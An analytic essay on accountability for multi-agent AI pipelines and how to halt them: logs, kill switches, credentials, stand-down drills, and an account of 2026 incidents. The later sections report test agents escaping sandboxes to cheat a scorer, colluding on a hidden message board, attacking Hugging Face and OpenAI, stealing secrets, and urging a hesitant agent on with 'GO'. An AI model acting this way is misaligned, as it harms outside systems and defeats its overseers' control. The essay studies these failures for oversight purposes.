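Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) go much further in *The Accountability Horizon*, claiming that once AI agents are autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can be legitimate, however good the records and audits.

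Their model contains people and AI agents who influence one another. At least one loop has to run through both, as when a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, a physician reviews the recommendation, and her updates go back to the diagnostic model. For each type of outcome, the people and agents receive shares of responsibility, which must satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: an agent has a share only if its action affects the probability of the outcome.
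- Foreseeability Bound: an agent's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome given what the agent did and what it knew.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one share reaches a fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

An AI agent's autonomy score is the product of two fractions, which measure how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let A be the lowest score among the AI agents in such loops and n the number of members in the smallest loop, counting people and AI agents. The theorem is that no division of responsibility satisfies all the axioms if

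A > 1 − 1/n.

The right-hand side is the "accountability horizon" of the title. The proof starts from an outcome that only the members of the loop can affect, so by Attributability only they can have shares in it. By a lemma, none of them can foresee it with probability above 1 − A, because everyone's prediction depends on agents whose private beliefs they can't see. By the Foreseeability Bound, their shares add up to at most n(1 − A). If A is above the threshold, this bound is less than 1, and Completeness fails.

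In one of their examples, ten traders and compliance officers work with eight trading agents. The smallest loop has three members, so the threshold for A is 0.667. With A at 0.621, the three members' shares can add up to 3 × 0.379, or about 1.14, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If the agents become slightly more autonomous and A rises to 0.7, the shares can add up to at most 0.9, which leaves at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

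This contradiction comes mostly from the Foreseeability Bound and Completeness, which together are too demanding even for ordinary cases. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that Non-Vacuity plays no part in it. Suppose a woman drives home drunk, with one chance in a thousand of hitting someone, and she hits someone. The Foreseeability Bound caps her share of the responsibility at 0.001. Nobody else was involved, so the other 99.9% is unassigned, even though the case has no loop and no AI. We normally ask whether she should have taken the risk, and the answer doesn't depend on the crash having been likely.

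Two clerks who leak the same secret can each be fully responsible, and Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility for the insurer's four models add up to 2. Completeness, however, treats responsibility as a fixed total divided among agents. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider weakening the axioms. If Completeness requires only that the shares reach some fraction of 1, the threshold rises but doesn't disappear. If Attributability requires only that the group as a whole had a causal path to the outcome, the impossibility disappears. They also suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions of agents.

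The lemma also looks wrong. Suppose the pipeline either overpays or doesn't, and only the members of the loop can affect which outcome occurs. The lemma then applies to both outcomes. With A at 0.7, no member could give either outcome a probability above 0.3, yet each member's probabilities for the two must add up to 1. The mistake seems to be that the bound ignores how likely an outcome was to begin with. Someone who knows nothing about the models' beliefs can still know that the pipeline overpays on most days. So the paper hasn't established the theorem as stated, although the axioms do conflict whenever nobody could have thought the outcome at all likely.

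It is also an odd model of many hands. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.9 for a loop of ten, so adding members makes it easier to assign all the responsibility. The model also lets AI agents hold shares of responsibility. If only people can be responsible, a loop with one person violates the axioms at any autonomy level A above zero, because that person's share can't exceed 1 − A.

The paper is a preprint and names no journal or conference that has reviewed it. In its experiments on 3,000 randomly generated systems, the predicted threshold held without exception. But the program calculated the missing responsibility using the theorem's own formula, so this result was almost guaranteed. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the experiments test only internal consistency and that the next step is to measure autonomy in real deployments.

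The theorem is less useful for the question of stopping than its title suggests. It does not apply to systems in which work flows only one way, or to loops that contain no human. Both exceptions cover the insurer's pipeline, even though nobody there has the job of halting it.

Suppose the insurer gives an engineer a screen that shows what one of the models is doing and a button that halts it. By the paper's definitions, she and the model form a loop of two, which has the lowest possible threshold. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the pipeline becomes harder to govern because she can now monitor and stop one of its models.

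If the button works and only she can press it, her decision determines whether the payments continue. She can foresee with near certainty that they will continue if she does nothing, no matter how independent the models' beliefs are of hers. The four axioms therefore allow her to bear practically all the responsibility for letting them continue.

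## Whether a pipeline can be traced and stopped as a whole

An engineer with a working stop button is easy to hold responsible, so assigning responsibility depends heavily on whether anyone can build her one. A pipeline can log every message between its components, which gives it much better records than a ministry with patchy minutes, and because it is software, someone can switch it off. But an accurate record of every step may contain no sign of an error, and switching off the software does not cancel a payment order that the bank has already accepted.

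### What the logs contain

For the €1,000 claim, the insurer's log would contain the sum after each of the four models, along with the time and the model's name. All four entries would be true, and none would look odd, because the log doesn't contain what a correct model would have passed on. Solozobov likewise argues that many decision systems' logs hold enough to replay a decision but too little to judge whether the process behind it was appropriate.

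Solozobov lists six kinds of evidence that a decision record should contain. Solozobov judges that a system of fixed rules inherently supplies five of them, while agentic systems, in which models choose their own steps and delegate work, fully supply none. These ratings are based on analysis, not measurements.

Solozobov also points out that proof of whether a decision was right may arrive months later or never. This is a serious problem for the insurer, because most claimants who are overpaid by an eighth don't complain. Solozobov proposes software that monitors the statistics of a system's decisions for changes. But the insurer's errors are constant, so there is normally no change to detect. The best opportunity to detect one would have been when the insurer added model 4 and the average payment rose by 3%.

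Even when a failure is known, it is hard to tell from the logs which agent caused it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. The researchers then tested whether language models could identify both from the logs. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. These models are now old, so current ones may well do better.

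A better model would not help the insurer, though. Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if several errors qualify, they choose the earliest. None of the insurer's four errors passes this but-for test, so the log contains no decisive error for a model to find.

Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, used 150 logs to sort failures into 14 kinds, without looking for a single culprit. Their human annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They then used a language model to label more than 1,600 logs from seven multi-agent frameworks. The 14 kinds fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the work. The insurer's problem would fit best in the last group, since nobody compares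 the final sum with the documents. This classification is more useful to the insurer than a culprit, because it suggests adding a check at the end.

Both studies used logs of runs that had ended. This works for repairing a system, but someone who has to stop one needs to notice the fault while the system is running.

### Noticing a fault during a run

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to do this on 28 July 2026, while testing the hacking abilities of AI agents. That morning, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the team began reviewing what the agent had done, and they found that it had proposed a malicious change to the code of a real open-source project. AISI declared a security incident and stopped all related evaluations. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We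 Have Lost Control Of AI*, AISI had ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

The alarm was about traffic, and nobody had to find the agent's first mistake before responding. AISI also stopped the related evaluations without first establishing which were faulty. So stopping a pipeline takes much less tracing than repairing it.

For the insurer, the equivalent of AISI's traffic monitor would be a daily comparison of a few payments with the original documents.

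### A full halt of the claims pipeline

On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents, which formal guidance will eventually replace. The advice is mainly for organisations whose agents have a lot of autonomy, but much of it also applies to simpler pipelines. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" immediately once they detect an incident or receive a report of one. Ending the agent's process may not be enough, so the NCSC says organisations should also be able to restrict network access quickly and interrupt the link between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

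For the insurer, a full halt would take six steps:

| Step | Who can do it | What may happen if the insurer skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the orchestrator and all copies | Payments team | Copies keep assigning claims to models |
| Cancel credentials | Administrators of each account | A copy that nobody found keeps sending payments |
| Cut network links | Network administrators | Connections that are already open stay usable |
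| Freeze the queues | Payments team | Waiting claims go out when anything restarts |
| Recall payments | The bank, at the insurer's request | The bank carries out orders it has accepted |
| Check outside records | Someone outside the payments team | Nobody knows whether the halt worked |

This order works for explaining a halt but probably not for carrying one out. Finding every copy can take hours, while cutting the connection to the bank takes a moment and prevents new payment orders from every copy, including those nobody has found. In an emergency, the insurer should therefore cut the outside connections first and look for the copies afterwards.

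The network step is much easier if the insurer has restricted the network beforehand. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, describes the NCSC's four levels of restriction:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach only an approved list of destinations.
3. It can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. It has no outside access, and the model runs inside the same closed environment.

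The insurer's pipeline has to reach three vendors and a bank, so level 2 is the strictest it can use. Its approved list could have four entries, and those would be all the connections to cut. At level 1, nobody could write a complete list. At level 4, cutting the outside network would not stop the agent, because it could still reach its model. Someone would have to stop the machine or cut the link between the agent and the model.

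Cutting off the models doesn't stop everything either. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to tools and accounts. Without its model, an agent can't choose a next action, but an ordinary program can still finish a task already under way. If model 4 has already returned €1,125.51 for a claim, the payment tool can send the order without another answer from any model. So the insurer has to cut the link to the bank as well as the links to the vendors.

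The NCSC's list of credentials includes API keys, which identify a program to an online service; OAuth grants, which let one service act for a user on another; SSH keys, which are used to log in to remote machines; and sessions that are already open. Permission settings can remain after all of these are gone. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, a security director describes an agent with an identity on Microsoft's Entra platform that can also work in Google Cloud, because someone configured Google's platform to trust Entra's tokens. When the agent is retired, he advises, someone has to remove that trust setting too.

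The insurer should also make sure its payment tool and finance staff have separate bank credentials. If they share credentials, cancelling the tool's access also locks out the staff who need to recall the payments.

Freezing a queue is better than emptying it, because people with genuine claims in it are still owed money. Freezing also preserves evidence. In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of highly capable AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, these include preserving models and their environments as far as an investigation needs them. Retiring an agent is different, because the aim can be to remove nearly every trace of it.

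A Gulf News opinion article uses a similar example of a payment already on its way. After stopping the agent, the business has to check whether each payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. Suppose the insurer's bank collects orders all day and carries them out at 6 p.m. A halt at 5 p.m. could stop that day's overpayments of about €63,000, but after 6 p.m. the insurer would have to ask claimants for the money back or write it off. The best time to check for errors is therefore before the bank's deadline. Customer records also have to be checked, because halting further changes doesn't correct the earlier ones.

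The last step should rely on records that the pipeline doesn't produce. The insurer could ask the bank which orders it has received since the halt, and ask the vendors whether they are still getting requests. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose main interface acknowledges an order to stop while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service. A lack of visible activity is especially weak evidence of a full stop if some jobs run on a schedule. If one of the insurer's copies runs every Monday to retry failed payments, a lack of activity on Friday afternoon doesn't show that it has been shut down.

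Under the American practices, operators should check that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting a pipeline. The insurer would also need to recalculate the sums in the frozen queue, because the claims there already contain the errors of whichever models had processed them.

### Identities, owners and delegation

Whoever halts the pipeline needs an existing record of what is running, because the people who built the pipeline may be asleep or have left the company.

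The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from those of human users and other systems. Heaton points out that staff can then tell which agent did something odd at 2 a.m. and switch off only that one. They can't do this if the agents share an identity. If all the insurer's components use one key to the customer database, the log will show only that "the pipeline" changed a record, and cancelling the key will cut off every component, along with any unrelated program that uses it.

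An agent's identity shows which software acted, but someone must also be responsible for that software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC wants someone named as responsible for what agents do. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC had earlier urged organisations to decide, before deployment, who owns an agentic system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. At the insurer these could be different people, so the head of claims might own the system while an engineer on night duty stops it. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, thinks rules for agents should start from the principle that someone owns each agent and is responsible for it, though he expects this to be hard to put into practice.

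Ownership is harder to track when agents start other agents. An engineer can trace every agent down from the orchestrator using a chain of delegation, a record of who started each agent, on whose authority and with what limits. Suppose the orchestrator starts 5 agents, each of those starts 5 more, and each of those starts another 5, for a total of 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 agents. If the software records each hand-over with 99% reliability, independently of the others, the chance of finding an agent at the bottom is 0.99³, or about 97%. On average, a search from the top would miss about four of the 155, and if those four had valid credentials, they could still send many payments.

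Expiring credentials help with the missing four. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes that credentials should expire at a set time and that any delegated task should inherit the same limits. An agent that nobody can find would then still lose its access. If the insurer pays 500 claims a day at an even rate, a lost agent that handled all of them with a 24-hour credential could overpay by up to €63,000 before it expired. With a 15-minute credential, it could process about five claims and overpay by about €650. The NCSC also recommends the shortest workable lifetime for credentials. However, some service has to keep issuing new ones, and that service has to be stopped too, because an agent that can renew its own credential keeps its access.

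Delegation records cover only links that somebody planned. In the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate communicated through an unauthorised message board. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in their controls and escape a closed environment. Under the American practices, operators should watch for ways of copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or running a model unmonitored. An engineer who has halted every agent on the register therefore can't be sure that no others are running, which is another reason to block payments from outside the pipeline.

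Outsiders may be the first to notice a problem, but they need to know whom to contact. The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace, for example by using internet addresses that anyone can look up and adding identifying information to outgoing messages. If vendor B's agent is booking repairs that nobody wants, a builder who receives a booking marked with the insurer's name and contact details can report it. On an open network without a shared orchestrator, such a report may be the only way for the owner to learn that their agent needs stopping.

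### Stand-down drills

A written plan for stopping AI agents may not work. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, published in *Homeland Security Newswire*, describes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it can no longer reach any systems and is no longer doing anything. The article argues that organisations should give agents no access to their systems until they have passed this test, and that agents that work as a team must be tested as a team.

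Under this definition, an agent's own report that it has stopped is not enough. A model can generate the sentence "I have stopped all activity" while its harness continues to use tools. Instructing a model to stop is also unreliable because long-running agents compress their earlier text to save space, and the NCSC warns that this can remove important constraints. It advises repeating critical instructions and never relying on them alone.

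Tsipursky suggests a drill for broadband companies that the insurer could easily copy. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a pending message to a vendor and a queued account update. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened. Tsipursky would also plant an instruction in an outside document, perhaps presented as a new company policy, to see whether the agent treats it as an order.

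The insurer could run this drill by sending twenty invented claims through a test copy of the pipeline that ends in a simulated bank. After the simulated bank has accepted eight payment orders, the engineer gives the command to stop. The drill succeeds if no ninth order arrives, even after the test copy has been running long enough for every retry and scheduled job to come due. The eight accepted orders would also test whether staff know whom to call at the bank and can get an answer.

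A test copy may lack some of the connections that make the real pipeline hard to stop, such as a forgotten trust setting. So the insurer should sometimes run the drill on the real pipeline too, when engineers are at work and few claims are waiting.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop is reliable. If an engineer runs a drill every month for a year and all twelve succeed, the real failure rate could still be as high as 22%. A stop that fails 22% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing twelve drills in a row, assuming the drills are independent and the pipeline doesn't change. The insurer learns more from a failed drill, because it can find out why and repair the fault.

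A drill with a well-behaved agent also doesn't show what happens when an agent works around its controls. The American practices recommend having people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment, with AI systems used only where they couldn't harm critical systems. For ordinary companies, it is probably cheaper to put the means of stopping an agent where the agent can't reach it. For example, an agent that can only send claims to a vendor can't undo a halt by changing the insurer's network settings.

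Both articles on drills are proposals and report no results, so it is uncertain how often real pipelines would pass.

### The cost of stopping too much

A stop can itself do harm. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Small Wars Journal's summary of an article by Alan Rozenshtein, reports that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so the order became in effect a global shutdown. An insurer that can't tell its agents apart would have the same problem on a smaller scale, because it could only stop everything.

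Separate identities let a company stop one agent and leave the rest running, but this isn't always the right choice. Stopping only one of the insurer's four models wouldn't be enough, so the insurer has to stop all payments or find a way to pay claims without the pipeline.

Whether to stop all payments depends partly on how long the repair will take. Suppose that each day of delay costs c euros per claim, counting the claimant's trouble and the insurer's extra work. A halt of d days avoids overpayments of 500 × €125.51 × d. But claims due on the first day wait d days, those due on the second wait d − 1, and so on, so the delay costs 500 × c × d(d + 1)/2. The two amounts are equal when

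c = €251/(d + 1).

A one-day halt is worthwhile if a day's delay costs less than about €126 per claim. A nine-day halt is worthwhile only if a day's delay costs less than about €25 per claim, and that assumes staff can clear the whole backlog on the day the pipeline restarts. For a family with no roof, even one day's delay could cost more than either figure. The insurer could therefore halt at once but set a deadline for switching to another way of paying claims.

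One option is to pay 85% of the pipeline's figure immediately and settle the rest after the repair. For the example claim, that would be €956.68, leaving the claimant to wait for only €43.32 of the €1,000 due. Someone would have to build and test this arrangement in advance, since a team shouldn't be writing new payment software during an emergency. But stopping the pipeline would then do claimants much less harm, and an engineer who knows they will still get most of their money has less reason to hesitate.

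Vendors can also stop the pipeline without the insurer's agreement. If vendor A withdraws its models, the insurer loses the first and last of its four. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* warns businesses that hosting a model in the UK doesn't prevent its supplier from shutting it down, and that a business which relies on AI too heavily may break rules on keeping its services running. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* quotes a security vendor's executive who fears that a shutdown triggered too aggressively could disrupt customers' work overnight. He has products to sell, but the Anthropic order suggests the worry is reasonable. The 85% arrangement wouldn't help, because it still needs the pipeline's figure, so the insurer would need people who can assess claims by hand.

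Fewer components would also reduce the damage from a stop. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including getting rid of low-value processes. If a published price list would work as well as model 2, the insurer could drop that model, and the model's vendor could no longer halt payments.

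False alarms are the other large problem, and they matter more when people expect to be blamed for stopping a system needlessly. According to Gulf News, OpenAI relieves some of this pressure on staff with a rule for its most severe monitoring alerts: the relevant activity should pause unless responders establish, within 30 minutes of being paged, that the alert is false. Staff who are unsure don't have to justify a pause, because the burden is on whoever wants to keep the system running to find out that it is safe. The insurer could easily afford to wait the half hour, during which its pipeline pays about ten claims and overpays by about €1,300. With an agent that is attacking another company's computers, it would be much safer to pause first and investigate afterwards.

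## Who could have stopped the agents in the incidents of 2026

OpenAI adopted its half-hour rule after agents it was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI owned the models, ran the test and controlled the computers the agents started from, so it could have stopped all of them by itself. It began stopping them on 19 July, eight days after the first break-in and nearly eight weeks after one of its own teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

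### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI runs the test with some safeguards switched off to find out how much its models can do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. By exploiting flaws in a shared software server, they reached the internet and left messages for one another.

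The best account of the scale is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff and a contractor to OpenAI for six days. They found that between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted clues about how to fool the test's scorer. In their messages, the agents assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved any agent's score.

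| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11 | Agents first break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it |
| 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation there |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and blocks the test |
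| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family of models |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that it closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a worried customer. On 20 July its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found in their own investigation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had used them. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) points out that this is how OpenAI learned it was the attacker. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems,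 companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as seeing "no malicious intent".

Hugging Face had the means and the authority to protect itself by locking the agents out, and it used both well, but it couldn't stop the whole system. METR found that some of the agents noted that their credentials no longer worked and then waited or looked for new ones. Over the following six days, agents attacked OpenAI's own systems instead.

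The attack moved so quickly that any hesitation in responding allowed many more actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from a later Hugging Face timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, an average of about 160 an hour. At that rate, a responder who took half an hour to decide whether an alert was real would have let through about 80 more.

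The attack had already slowed before Hugging Face acted. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR classed as the attack's most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them, since they had not discussed running out of budget. There is no evidence that anybody started such a process to protect Hugging Face, so as far as is known, nobody saw to it, in Goodin's sense, that those agents stopped.

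### Who knew, and who could act

The first warning came in late May, when an internal team at OpenAI observed an agent using a message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI doesn't say which team this was or whom it told.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared server as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

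A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the shared server and it went down. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used, and OpenAI paused a number of tests. OpenAI resumed them on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a few minutes after midnight on 8 July.

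OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the message board or of what it meant that agents were communicating. Yet on-call responders had described the board just eight days before. Set against the four conditions for being answerable for a stop, the parties look like this:

| | Knowledge | Technical means | Authority | Assigned duty |
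|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, late May | Saw the message board and the internet access | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| On-call staff, 27 June | Traced the message board to the test | Unknown | Gave advice, perhaps without the final say | Handling alerts |
| Incident leaders, 5–7 July | Knew that agents had taken over the server, but not about the board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face, 13 July | Knew about the break-in, but not whose agents they were | On its own systems | On its own systems | For its own systems |
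| OpenAI's responders, 19–20 July | Yes, once they had investigated the alert | Yes, but slow | Yes | Yes |

The restart on 7 July is the decision most open to question. Whoever approved it could have kept the tests off, and lacked only knowledge that colleagues already had. Under Thompson's criteria, this ignorance is an excuse unless it was negligent. The leaders had just learned that agents under test had seized administrator control of a company server. Asking what the agents had used that control for, and whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before, would have been a modest precaution. OpenAI hasn't said whether the leaders could open the file containing the notes from 27 June. If they could, their excuse is weak. If the company's procedures kept the notes from them, more of the fault lies with whoever designed those procedures.

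The on-call staff have a better defence, because on 27 June, as far as they could tell, the agents had only misused OpenAI's own machines. A team that halted every test after odd behaviour would finish very few. Stopping that one run might not have prevented the attack. The stop in early July lasted two days, and the agents were back online within hours of the restart, partly because OpenAI had trained the research model during weeks when agents could already reach the message board and the internet. To prevent the attack, someone would probably have had to keep the tests off until they understood why agents kept getting out.

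OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, goes much further, claiming that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (quoted in Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). His claim is too strong if it means that OpenAI's staff could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. It is more persuasive about this kind of failure in general, because staff had already seen agents get round the network limits more than once.

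Before 19 July nobody at OpenAI met all four conditions, so the case looks like a problem of many hands. It may meet the strict definition, if it is reasonable to hold the company responsible and each employee has a fair excuse. But OpenAI employed all these people, and its managers could have required the on-call staff to pass on what they found. Up to 7 July, ordinary negligence in organising the response (in the everyday sense, since no court has ruled on it) explains the failure to stop the agents better than the number of people involved does. From 8 to 19 July the main problem was detection. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has installed since would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it improved that monitoring with the incident in view, so the claim is weak evidence that it would work in the next incident.

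Stopping the agents was slow even after the alert, which came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and at 16:48 an agent created an administrator account. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 such accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything involving the research model's family. Six days later they found another version still running.

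OpenAI is now building a tool to find and halt tests across the company, which suggests that its responders had no single command for this in July. It also plans to "clarify decision rights" for pausing or ending activity when models misbehave. Those rights were probably unclear before, so the on-call staff may well not have known in June whether they could order a stop.

Outsiders can't yet check any of this. METR's review didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's text, although METR stands by its conclusions. State officials are the most likely to obtain names and internal messages. Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that fifteen attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena in August, according to Axios'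 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Tests run by an outside firm

In another group of incidents, control was divided between companies. Irregular, an Israeli start-up, tests AI models' hacking skills for several developers. It puts a model in a simulated network of invented companies and asks it to break in. The network should have had no internet connection, but in some tests it had one, and the models broke into real companies.

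| Developer | Who noticed | Who stopped the activity | Did the model stop by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic, in a review of past runs | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Irregular, which told Meta | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google | Irregular, which told Google | The model, according to Google | Yes, in all three cases, according to Google |
| OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | It went on to exploit the real site |

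(OpenAI's case here is a separate and much smaller one than the attack on Hugging Face. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea* mixes them up and counts Hugging Face among Irregular's tests, but OpenAI ran that test itself.)

Anthropic announced on 30 July that three of its Claude models had got into the production systems of three organisations. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The models had been told that their environment was simulated, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Most of their methods were basic, such as trying weak passwords. At OpenAI, an invented target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one.

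The companies describe the fault differently. Meta blames "a misconfiguration by Irregular". According to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Anthropic describes a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which implies that both sides had some part in it. Irregular describes the cases as the same problem with its test environment.

Either side could presumably have ended a run, Irregular by disconnecting the network and the developer by cutting off its model. Neither did, because neither knew that anything was wrong. Somebody could easily have found out in advance by trying to open a public website from inside the simulation. If Anthropic's staff thought that Irregular had closed the connection, and Irregular's thought that Anthropic wanted it open, each could have sincerely believed that the check was not their job. Of all the incidents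 of 2026, this comes closest to a problem of many hands, although it involved only two companies and could have been settled by a line in the contract saying who must test the connection before each run. Without that line, both companies were careless, and the problem went undetected until somebody reread the logs.

Google's case is the only one in which the developer says the model itself stopped. In May, its model, Gemini, got into three companies' systems by guessing login details or finding them in public code. Heather Adkins, a security vice-president at Google, told the Guardian that the model stopped in all three cases, according to Antena 3. Google says Gemini stopped once it had identified the company as real. No independent account confirms this, and the model had already logged in by then. Still, if Google's account is right, Gemini did the least harm of any model in these tests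 for which details are public.

Recognising that a target is real may lead one model to stop but have little effect on another, so it would be unwise to rely on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had evidence that their target was real. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in, although their reasoning text described the attack as out of scope. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agents had conventions for calling a halt, with words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, but they used them to avoid interfering with one another. Even when a model does stop, its developer may not learn of the incident for months. Gemini's break-ins happened in May, and Google learned of them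 from Irregular at the end of July.

The public found out even later. Google saw no need for an announcement because the companies had suffered no damage, though it made sure they were told. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular informed all four developers in late July and that they went public separately, with Google last, in September. If so, it isn't clear whether Anthropic's review or Irregular's message came first. When Martin asked Irregular in early August whether the problem had affected other clients, the firm declined to answer, although on Constantin's account it had already told Google. The break-ins were over, so these delays didn't prolong them, but they left other firms without a reason to check their own systems for similar intrusions.

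IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* also lists Australian government websites among the alleged targets of OpenAI's agents. It gives no dates for those incidents, so readers can't tell how long OpenAI knew about them before it told the Australian authorities, which is the most important question for those authorities.

### Pauses, and a stop that took two hours

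When a developer halts its own training, a single company has the knowledge, the means and the authority to do it, and usually someone whose job it is. OpenAI halted its own training several times. On 25 July, having already locked away the research model's weights, it stopped all training and use of that model and of models derived from it. It also delayed its largest planned training runs and, according to Axios, the release of its next model, Astra. In August it announced a two-week pause that covered only reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at deployment, although Antena 3 describes it as a halt to developing its models.

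OpenAI attributes the decision to the Hugging Face attack and, separately, to Astra's own capabilities, which it believed called for stronger safeguards first. It doesn't say who made it. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security, so the leadership presumably decided. The record is incomplete, but this isn't a problem of many hands, because the chief executive can be asked to answer for the decision.

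These pauses show that OpenAI could stop a lot of work when its leaders wanted to, but not that it could stop an agent in the middle of an attack. A planned pause has no deadline and doesn't require anyone to find copies of an agent that are exchanging stolen credentials.

On 20 September, less than four weeks after publishing its plans for faster responses, OpenAI again had to make an urgent stop. An agent in a training run for an unreleased model escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever the models could use tools.

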